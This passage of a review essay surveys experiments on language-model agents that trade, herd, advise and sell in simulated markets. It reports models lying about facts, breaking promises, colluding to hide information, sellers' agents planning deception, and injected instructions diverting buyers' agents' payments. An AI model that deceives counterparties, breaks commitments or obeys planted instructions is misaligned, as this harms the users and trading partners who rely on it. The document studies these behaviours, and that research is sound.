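| Relative odds | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Agents were most candid in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end. Galanis concludes that they reacted to the round numbers in their instructions and did not work backwards from their own last trade. Each agent knew how long its market would last, so an agent that planned ahead would have had reason to be candid in its last trade, when it had nothing to lose by revealing what it knew. But in nine-round markets, trader 3 became more candid in round 6, when it still had a trade to come. Traders 1 and 2 made their last trades in rounds 7 and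 8 and were hardly more open then than at the start.

The behaviour of traders 1 and 2 is the weaker part of this argument. A trader neither gains nor loses money by revealing its signal after the last trade, so a selfish planner might well stay silent. Trader 3's early disclosure is harder to reconcile with planning, because it gave away information that the agent could still have used. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 are always trader 3's turns, so the pattern could come from trading third rather than from the round numbers, but trader 3 would still be ignoring how many trades it had left.

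### Human traders in the laboratory

Nobody has run Galanis's markets with people, so the comparison with human reasoning relies on different games. But economists have studied for decades how well human traders pool private signals. In the classic experiment, described in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988), a certificate paid one of three amounts, depending on which of three random events happened. Half the traders learned that one of the other two events had not happened, and the other half learned that the second had not, so together they knew which event had.

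Suppose the certificate is equally likely to pay 50, 240 or 490, and the true value is 50. Traders who know that it isn't 240 expect it to pay 270 on average, and those who know that it isn't 490 expect 145. If nobody learns from the trading, the first group buys at any price up to 270, and the price settles there. If the traders pool their signals, the price falls to 50.

Plott and Sunder found that prices reflected the pooled signals when each event had its own contract, and also when a single certificate paid every trader the same amount. Prices did not reflect the pooled signals when a single certificate paid different traders different amounts.

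In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) repeated the two successful designs with four times as much data and could not reproduce the result. Prices were no closer to the fully informed value than to the price traders would set if they learned nothing from each other. When the researchers combined the two designs, giving each event its own contract and paying everyone the same, prices were closer to the fully informed value in all eight sessions. In a later version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, they called aggregation "fragile".

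Galanis's markets, like most prediction markets, have both features, so the language models failed in the kind of market where people did best. But the people had practice, whereas the language models started each market with no memory of earlier ones. In one of the combined designs, people traded a contract worth 525 at an average of 230 in the first period and 510 in the twelfth. The reasoning people needed was also simpler than in the Very Hard market.

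Human markets can also fail badly. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, analysed the 664 markets mentioned earlier, where prices reflected less than half of the private information. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, describe markets in which prices were fairly steady but uncorrelated with the asset's value. A steady price is therefore no evidence that traders have pooled what they know, including in the language models' markets where the price stayed near 0.5.

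### Bubbles and collusion among artificial traders

Other experiments test whether language models trade sensibly when there is little or no private information to pool. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a market in which people reliably produce bubbles, even though they know what the asset is worth. Language models kept the price near that value. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found more human-like behaviour in a simulated auction. Their agents expected recent price changes to continue, and altering the instructions made bubbles larger or smaller. A third study, *Machine Spirits* (2026), which Galanis cites, observed both outcomes and found that advanced models exploited less sophisticated ones. Trading near a published value is much easier than inferring a hidden one, so the good behaviour in Henning's markets doesn't conflict with the failures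 in Galanis's.

Agents that understand a market well may still keep information out of the price because doing so is more profitable. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders that use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a strategy by trial and error. The traders have private information about an asset and repeatedly trade it alongside others who lack that information. If the informed traders all trade cautiously, the price reveals less of what they know and they earn more as a group, although each could earn more by trading aggressively while the rest held back. They learned to hold back without agreement or communication, and prices became less informative.

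Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happens. When random trading is light and many investors attend little to information, traders can tell from the price whether somebody has traded too aggressively. They learn to retaliate by trading aggressively themselves, and the threat of retaliation keeps everyone cautious. Under other conditions, the cause is a flaw in how the traders learn. An algorithm that loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck may abandon the strategy for good, even if it would be profitable on average. If all the traders use similar algorithms, they all make this mistake and benefit from it.

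Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires a secret agreement. This distinction matters legally, but the price is equally uninformative whatever the behaviour is called.

Galanis's markets were unlikely to produce this result because the agents had at most three trades each and could not learn from one market to the next. The source of profit is also different. Dou's traders profit at the expense of less informed investors, so as a group they gain by hiding what they know. Under a market scoring rule, the traders' total profit is highest when the final price is right, though individual agents may still hide information to take a larger share. An operator who worries about collusion therefore has a reason to pay for information through a subsidised market maker.

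### From three traders to a real market

Galanis used an automatic market maker so that agents could always trade immediately, which meant that a shortage of buyers or sellers could not explain a wrong price. Many real markets do not guarantee immediate trades. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (a 2026 study) has language models trade with each other through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. In its pilot runs, agents instructed to avoid risk rarely traded and mostly put their money elsewhere, so the researchers removed them. In a live market, little of the evidence held by such agents would reach the price.

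In a market with three traders, each also has great influence, and the last to trade sets the final price. In a larger market, another trader can correct a mistake, and this need not take much money. In the Easy market described above, trader 1 had £534 left after its first purchase, enough to push the price from almost 1 to below 0.01. One capable trader might therefore be enough. Galanis cites a 2024 study of real prediction markets with the same scoring rule, in which informed traders were a small minority but markets that included them forecast better. However, a confused or dishonest trader can move a correct price to a wrong one for just as little money.

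Adding traders helps less if they run the same model and share its errors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises this concern for markets. Galanis's experiment offers limited evidence on this because only four of the twelve January teams mixed models. Teams whose members differed more in ability had smaller errors in the worst fifth of markets but were no more accurate on average.

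The experiment was easier than real trading in one respect, because every agent knew exactly what kind of evidence the others had. This allowed trader 3 to draw a conclusion from an unchanged price. Traders on a public exchange aren't told what kind of evidence others have, and an unchanged price there may only mean that no informed trader has looked at the question.

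## Experiments on language models that see what others chose

An agent that sees a download count learns what others chose but not why. In theory, a few early choices can start an information cascade, in which later agents ignore their own evidence. Language models follow other agents' choices in some experiments, a behaviour researchers call herding. In other experiments, they rely on their own evidence more than people do.

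### The Music Lab experiments

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab study, in which people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Each person entered one of nine "worlds" with the same songs. Eight worlds showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, and the ninth showed no counts. Showing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

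In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in October 2026 with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, which the models were unlikely to know from training. Each agent received a short personal profile that included its favourite kinds of music. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent started.

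Each model had 17 worlds and 12,960 agents:

| Worlds | Agents in each | What the agents see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, without counts |
| 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| 8 | 720 | Titles ranked by count, with counts |

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Divergence compares a world that has counts with the independent world, which has none. If pᵢ is song i's share of the recommendations in the world with counts and rᵢ is its share in the independent world, the divergence is

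p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄₈ ln(p₄₈/r₄₈).

Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with counts, when both worlds have the same model and rules.

Suppose there are only two songs, and each gets half the recommendations when agents see no counts. If song A gets 90% in every world with counts, the divergence is 0.37 and the unpredictability is zero. If A gets 90% in half of these worlds and B gets 90% in the rest, the divergence is still 0.37, but the unpredictability is above zero because the winner depends on which song took an early lead.

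### What the counts did

Every model's recommendations moved away from its independent choices. On average, divergence was about nine times the human benchmark when agents saw counts, and about four times when the titles were also ranked. Ranking increased the models' mean divergence by 65%, and every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 diverged more. The ratio to the human benchmark fell because ranking increased human divergence by a larger proportion.

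With ranked titles, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds, which is more than the average share of the 48 songs (2.1%). About 57% of the recommendations in one world would have to go to different songs to match another world's results, compared with about 7% for two groups of agents that saw no counts.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models when they saw counts and 3.2 times as far when the titles were also ranked. They were nearly twice as unpredictable. With ranked titles, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

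More capable models herded less. With ranked titles, the rank correlation between divergence and a standard capability index was −0.85. But the reasoning models averaged 32 on that index and the others 11, so we can't tell from this sample how much of the difference in herding comes from reasoning and how much from general ability.

### Whether later choices corrected early ones

In the human experiments, early luck influenced choices less over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's sequence of choices in half and compared each half with the ranking from the independent world. Among people, the second half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds, and with ranked titles the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Among the models, the second half was closer in some worlds and further away in others, and with ranked titles the average change was near zero. The models' choices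 might still have moved closer to the independent ranking over a longer sequence.

The table shows how closely songs' shares in the worlds with counts followed their shares in the independent world, and how closely later choices followed those of the first 30 agents or people.

| | Random order: independent world | Random order: first 30 | Ranked: independent world | Ranked: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
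| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Some of the agreement with the first 30 agents would occur without any influence, because copies of one model have similar tastes and a sample of 30 is a good guide to the rest. Shared taste can't explain the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B with ranked titles. Its later choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 agents, while the correlation between shares with and without counts was only 0.12.

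Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark because the two studies differed in several ways. People heard music, downloaded songs and chose how many to try, while the models read lyrics, made recommendations and had to pick exactly four. People also tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, which most models did not. This tendency probably exaggerates how strongly people responded to popularity in the ranked worlds, so the real gap between people and models there may be larger than the figures show.

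### Private evidence against public evidence

In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), agents had evidence about a question with a right answer, whereas agents in the Music Lab task had only their tastes to weigh against the crowd's choices. The question was whether to buy a car that was equally likely to be good or bad. Agents decided one after another, and each saw the earlier decisions and a private message about the car.

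EXAONE Deep 32B, a reasoning model from LG and the only model in the experiment, gave too much weight to messages that contradicted its prior belief and too little to messages that agreed with it. It therefore needed stronger public evidence than an ideal reasoner before ignoring its own message. Like overconfidence in the software update example, this bias keeps private evidence reaching later agents.

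Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, also found that language models rely mostly on private information. They repeated a herding experiment first run with financial professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their private signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. Cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's.

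Resisting cascades gives limited protection if somebody else controls the quality of the evidence. Arghal and colleagues added a planner that could not falsify private messages but could choose, at a cost, how accurate each one would be. Suppose the public belief that the car is good is 65%, and the usual message is right 70% of the time. A bad report would stop an ideal agent from buying. If a planner that wants sales lowers the accuracy to just under 65%, the agent will buy regardless of the message, which starts a cascade. When the car was bad, planners of this kind reduced the agents' combined payoff by 40–50%, both with ideal agents and with language models as planner and agents.

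### Why the results differ

An agent acting as a car buyer or an investor has a private signal about the right answer, but an agent in the Music Lab task picks four songs before reading any lyrics, so it can judge them only by their titles and the count of others' choices. If this difference matters, agents should herd less when they can read more lyrics. When Hashemi and colleagues let them pick 12 songs, mean divergence in the ranked worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell much less, from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points, so a lack of evidence is only part of the explanation.

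Factual questions are a better test, because some answers are easier to check than others. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 models answer questions alone, then again after reading that four peers all agreed on a different answer. The table shows how often a model gave up a right answer for the peers' wrong one.

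| Questions | Right answers given up |
|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 22.8% |
| Difficult science, multiple choice | 54.8% |
| Factual recall, no options given | 71.0% |

Across the 57 subjects in the general-knowledge set, the correlation between accuracy and giving in was −0.92, so models followed their peers most in subjects they knew least about. Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. Models still gave up 14.7% of these on general knowledge and 34.4% on science.

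Other experiments are consistent with this. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models readily moved to an answer close to their own but hardly ever to a distant one. Many songs are about equally acceptable, so choosing the popular one requires only a small move. In a stock-market simulation, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), agents saw how many others used each trading style and how well it performed. Most of the models tested gave more weight to performance than to popularity, even when their instructions gave them a tendency to herd.

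The choice of model also explains some of the conflict. EXAONE Deep is a reasoning model, and reasoning models herded less in the Music Lab task, though all five still moved away from their independent choices. Arghal and colleagues also compared models with an ideal reasoner, whereas Hashemi and colleagues compared them with people. That difference can't fully explain the conflict either, because Hansen and Lee's models herded less than people did. The task is therefore the most likely explanation, but none of these studies gave the same models both kinds of task.

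How an experiment presents the crowd can also affect the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises tests that show a model a fixed summary of its peers' choices, because advanced models can recognise a famous experiment and give the answer that seems expected. When agents instead had to learn each other's views through discussion, herding shrank and sometimes disappeared. This objection applies to Hussain and Nielbo's tests, but less to the Music Lab task, where earlier agents' real choices produced the counts. A model might still recognise that design, though.

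### Predicting how far a post will spread

If herding depends so much on the situation, testing one agent in one setting may reveal little about a large population. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, November 2026) examines what such a test has to measure. Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Network scientists call the spread of a post a cascade, although these agents have no private evidence to ignore.

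The experimenters start by making a few agents share the post. Any other agent sees the post only after an account it follows has shared it. The agent then reads the post, along with a sentence stating that m of the k accounts it follows support the post, and decides whether to share it. If it decides not to, the experimenters ask it again whenever more of the accounts it follows share the post.

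To measure one agent's response, Baumann and Starnini sent the same prompt to Mistral 7B, a small open model, 200 times for each post and each pair of numbers m and k. The fraction of yes answers is f(m, k). An agent with m sharing contacts has also had chances to share at every smaller number, so the probability that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

For example, if an agent's chance of sharing is 10% with one sharing contact, 20% with two and 30% with three, the probability that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

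The prediction combines F with the number of contacts agents have. The method starts with the first sharers, calculates how many agents they would persuade, uses the result as the new level of exposure, and repeats until nothing changes. The predictions closely matched full simulations in which a language model made every decision. They also showed how many initial sharers a post needed before it suddenly reached most of the network. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

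This match is unsurprising, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The failure of simpler predictions, which used only the fraction of contacts sharing, is more informative. They were wrong because an agent with 2 of its 10 contacts sharing passed the post on at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 of 100 did so 20–94% of the time, depending on the post. In networks with a few very well-connected accounts, these predictions missed the final number of sharers by an average of 17–38% of the network.

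How often agents shared a post also depended on its content. When one of three contacts shared a post supporting the right to own a gun, agents shared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, they shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. These measurements took about two million queries per post, for one small model and one prompt. Agents with memories or different personalities would need more measurements, since their responses would depend on more than m and k.

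### What an agent sees and what influences it

Baumann and Starnini's agents saw only a total. An agent that receives messages from many others may respond to only a few. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a model, SNLA, that separates which messages reach an agent (exposure) from how much each one changes the agent's belief (influence).

In the model, each source has a score for each reader. The score is the reader's exposure to the source multiplied by the source's prominence in the network. If sᵢⱼ is source j's score for reader i, then j's influence on i is

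sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / (sᵢ₁^(1/β) + … + sᵢₙ^(1/β)).

The number β is the width of attention. Suppose a reader has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Width β | Influence of each source |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81%, 15%, 4% |
| 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 3 | 39%, 33%, 29% |

Narrow attention has the same effect as the hub in the earlier averaging model. If one agent is every other agent's top source and attention is narrow enough, the consensus contains no more information than eight independent estimates, however many agents there are. Wide attention fully fixes this only if all agents have the same number of connections.

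Liu and colleagues tested the idea with 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on tasks from HiddenBench, the benchmark in which each agent holds a different clue. They put a confident but wrong agent in the most prominent position. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. Without the wrong agent, narrow attention did not cause the collapse.

In these tests, the experimenters set β, which controlled how narrowly the system selected the peers' messages to show each agent. With a narrow setting, agents saw messages from only the most prominent peers. The result is therefore a warning about systems that filter messages by prominence. The tests don't measure how a language model divides its attention among the messages it reads, so whether models also neglect messages they receive remains open.

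### Measures that reduced herding

Hiding the counts worked best in the Music Lab task, cutting the difference between groups from about 57% of recommendations to 7%. Showing counts without ranking the titles also helped most models, but much less.

Independent answers help only if the system uses them. Hussain and Nielbo's models all answered alone first, and many then abandoned correct answers. A system can avoid this by recording the first answers and combining them. In the earlier study, a vote taken before a debate was more accurate than the debate.

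Independence also can't remove a preference that all the agents share. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language models chose carriers in a simulated freight market. Their choices were already concentrated before any agent could have copied another.

Liu and colleagues tried to equalise influence while agents talked. Their method gives each source a penalty that rises when the source gets more than an equal share of the group's attention. A higher penalty reduces the source's weight with every reader. On the HiddenBench tasks with a wrong agent in the prominent position, this raised accuracy from 10% to 61% during the discussion. In Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden opponent, it raised accuracy only from 5% to 18%.

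The theorem behind this method assumes that everyone's evidence is equally good, in which case equal influence is best. Equal influence could do harm if the prominent agent is the best informed. In another of their tests, on a coordination task, groups did better when the more capable agents held the central positions.

Instructions to resist pressure have a similar drawback. Hussain and Nielbo tested six methods, measuring how often models kept right answers when their peers were wrong and how often they accepted corrections when their peers were right. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest published method made models keep right answers 7.9 percentage points more often but accept corrections 15.3 points less often. It would therefore raise accuracy only if right agents with wrong peers were more than about twice as common as wrong agents with right peers.

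A single peer that gave the right answer reduced the share of right answers lost to a wrong majority from 22.8% to 15.3% on general knowledge and from 71.0% to 54.9% on factual recall. Systems that pass on only the majority's answer lose this benefit.

Only telling models to reason through the question before answering improved both figures. On general-knowledge subjects where models could work out the answer, they kept 7.2 percentage points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On difficult science and factual recall, reasoning made them more resistant to wrong peers only by making them accept fewer corrections.

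## Experiments with misleading advisers, sellers and group members

No agent in the discussion experiments gained by lying. In the trading markets, some agents withheld or misstated their signals although nobody had told them to. False reports have three main causes: an agent may be honestly mistaken, its operator may have told it to mislead, or it may have an incentive to mislead, as a seller's agent does when buyers pay more for a higher rating.

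The remedy for a false statement depends on its cause. A more capable model should make fewer errors, and new rules can make lying unprofitable, but those rules may not deter an agent instructed to disrupt a group. A listener sees the same false statement whatever the cause. An experimenter who controls the agents' evidence, instructions and payoffs has a better chance of finding the cause.

### Advisers that exaggerate openly

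Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play Crawford and Sobel's adviser, which knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener's estimate to be too high by b. In theory, such an adviser can credibly reveal only which of a few intervals contains the number, and there are fewer intervals as b grows. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four reasoning models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model sent messages about the same 200 numbers at every value of b.

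The table shows how much the messages revealed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The averages leave out Llama 3.3, which often didn't follow the required format.

| Bias b | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models revealed less information as interests diverged, but always far more than the theory predicts. They mostly stated the true number plus b instead of being vague. Telling them to maximise their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. People also reveal more than the equilibrium predicts in games of this kind.

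This habit helps even a listener that believes everything the adviser says. Such a listener's estimate is off by b, which is 0.12 at the largest bias tested, while its typical error in the best equilibrium would be 0.19. The adviser then gets exactly the estimate it wants, but it gains nothing from a listener that subtracts b.

The newer models could be strategic when the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. The four older models almost never did. The formula is standard, so the newer models may have reproduced it from their training data instead of deriving it.

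Using the intervals would have been a mistake in this experiment, however, because the listener was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, and it learned to undo any constant exaggeration. With this listener, an adviser with b = 0.04 loses 0.0016 on average by adding its bias openly and 0.0148 by naming intervals. The results therefore don't show what these models would do when vagueness is the better strategy.

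Language models can handle advice much worse than that program does. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, had models find their way across small maps using another party's advice. On the first two maps, the models reached the goal 78.8% of the time with helpful advice and 3.8% with misleading advice. A second test, on 96 maps, included runs without advice. The models could see the whole map and all the rewards, so they could have checked the advice without penalty. Compared with no advice, misleading advice still lowered the success rates of two models from 2025, Command A by almost 19 percentage points and GPT-4.1 mini by about 13.5.

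### Claims that cost something to check

In MixTalk, a game by Mahmud and colleagues, language models play both sides. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and describes them to a receiver. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can check only a few, and each check lowers its payoff. It then estimates all the facts. The sender's payoff rises if the receiver overestimates certain facts. It falls slightly with each claim the sender makes, and the sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie.

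Five models, all from 2025, played 90 games in each pairing. The table shows average payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers, but five models are too few to establish a pattern. Kimi and Gemini were good senders and poor receivers, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

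The senders behaved very differently despite having the same instructions. Kimi lied freely about checkable facts. This worked in the 12-fact games but less well in the 24-fact games, where receivers caught it more often. Gemini left out more than half of the facts, weighted by importance, and receivers became suspicious. GPT-4.1 mini also left out a lot but told no lies.

As a receiver, GPT-4.1 mini estimated the facts about as accurately as the others, but its payoff was low because it spent far more on checks. GPT-5 mini disbelieved more true claims than any other receiver, 22% of the facts when weighted by importance, and still earned the highest average payoff. Grok also checked too much. When the researchers told it how often the best receivers had made each check and gave it a budget, it spent 18.7% less on checks in the larger games and its payoff rose by 6.5%.

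The researchers then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When claims cost nothing and could not be checked, Grok lied and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact that Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks and least accurate with none. The version without checks also removed the cost of making claims, so the checks may not account for the whole difference.

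With automatic checks, unravelling should have led Grok to disclose nearly everything. The charge for each claim may have stopped the unravelling early, as the cost of certificates did in the earlier example.

### Public promises

A promise is a report about the agent's own future behaviour. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models keep promises that nobody can enforce. Nine models, released between December 2024 and December 2025, played six games in groups of three to five.

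In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. If four players contribute everything, each ends with 7.5 tokens. If one of them promises to contribute but keeps its tokens, it ends with about 10.6 and the others with about 5.6.

The model read its own promise and the other players' promises, then privately chose an action. The table shows the share of all cases in which each model broke its promise.

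| Model | All broken promises | Gained without harming the group | Gained at the group's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 26% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 27% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 21% | 22% |
| GPT-5 nano | 55.5% | 34% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 27% | 9% |
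| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 12% | 3% |

The average was 56.6%. In the token game, four models broke 82–83% of their promises. One in six promises was to contribute nothing, so these models broke almost every promise to contribute.

Some broken promises look more like errors than selfishness. In about 24% of all cases, Llama 3.3 broke a promise without gaining from it, assuming that the others kept theirs. Qwen3-30B had the best record, but this may be because it was worse at finding profitable moves. In a game where most promises were worth breaking and doing so hurt nobody, it broke only 3–6% of them.

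Shi and colleagues used a language model to assess the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the nine models tested, most of this reasoning showed little or no awareness that a promise was being broken. This may be partly because the researchers wrote the promises, rather than letting the models choose to make them, and instructed the models to maximise their payoff. They expect that models would also break promises they had made themselves, but did not test this.

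In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models from 2024 and 2025 played ten rounds of simple games. In some games, the agents wrote each other a non-binding sentence before each round. With messages, agents changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without. They also chose the cooperative action 18–23 percentage points more often and earned more.

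Most of the change came from two models that had switched back and forth almost every round when they couldn't communicate. The result is consistent with the high rate of broken promises because the main measure was how steadily agents acted, not whether they did what they had said. It shows that unenforceable messages can be useful between agents that meet repeatedly.

### Buyers' and sellers' agents in a simulated market

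*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test by Microsoft researchers, a simulated market with up to 100 buyers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. The buyers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025.

A buyer wants certain items and certain features, such as tacos and outdoor seating. A complete match is worth twice the average price of the items, and anything less is worth nothing. If the average price is $11, a buyer that pays $10 for a complete match gains $12. If the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating, the buyer loses the $10.

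With ideal search, each buyer's agent received the three businesses that best matched its request, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total gain for buyers. With ordinary search, agents had to write their own queries and look through the results, but the leading commercial models still did better than a buyer that picks the cheapest suitable menu without asking about features. Talking to the businesses therefore gave agents useful information that a price list lacks.

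When the number of search results rose from three to 100, buyers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but did not choose better.

One likely reason is that agents took the first offer. They accepted it 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third, which gave the first offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. The gap was smallest for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, which makes the first offer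 more likely to be a bad one. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their offers.

The researchers also had some businesses advertise dishonestly, with fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses with fake credentials and invented popularity. Text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent was more effective than any of these claims. With GPT-4o and the two smaller models, it often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

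Resisting a fake award does not by itself show good judgment, because an agent that ignored all awards would also have passed this test but missed the information in genuine ones.

### Ratings and deposits

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, let the sellers decide whether to deceive, whereas the experimenters wrote the false claims in Microsoft's market. Their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for every buyer and seller. Sellers chose each product's true quality and its advertised quality. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, then left a rating that appeared after a delay.

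Under one set of rules, ratings are the only safeguard. Under the other, a seller may also back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant, which is $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim and receives the seller's deposit if the claim was false.

| Product | Seller's profit, no successful challenge | Seller's profit after a successful challenge |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly described | $4 | – |
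| Low quality, honestly described | $1 | – |
| Low quality, sold as high | $6 | −$2 |

A deceived buyer loses $4 without a deposit but comes out $3 ahead after a successful challenge, so it has a good reason to challenge. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability c, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8c dollars from the claim. Selling a good product honestly earns $4, so deception is less profitable than honesty once c exceeds a quarter.

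The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality products sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers as a group also earned more, because buyers bought more. According to Lei and colleagues, a 2025 experiment with language models as sellers and people as buyers also found that deposits reduced deception.

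Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. In the ratings-only market, all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating can no longer hurt, and 63.4% considered returning under a new identity. Theory predicts both of these weaknesses in reputation systems. But asking about a loophole may have suggested it to the model, so the sales figures are stronger evidence than the stated plans.

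In further runs, sellers read messages about rising fees, debts or a price war. With deposits, there were 0.0 deceptive sales when the messages described rising fees, 1.0 when they described debts and 8.0 when they described a price war, close to the 9.8 with ratings alone. Lei and colleagues attribute the price-war result to thinner profit margins, but the platform set all prices, so the price war took place only in the messages. Chance could also explain the result, because there were five runs and their results varied so much.

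Oddly, the ratings-only markets had far fewer deceptive sales in these stressful runs (7.4 to 9.8) than in the original run (45.8). Sellers could communicate only in the stressful runs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure.

Deposits worked here because a challenge always revealed the truth. They would work less well for products whose quality is a matter of opinion, or for advice that nobody can check until much later.

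### Groups with hostile members

Ratings and deposits may not deter an agent that is trying to disrupt a group, so the group has to limit that agent's influence. Lee and colleagues tested the filter described earlier, in which each agent drops up to F answers that it rates below its own. They compared it with an older method in which agents trust each answer according to the confidence its sender reports. The hostile agents sent a weaker model's answers and always reported full confidence.

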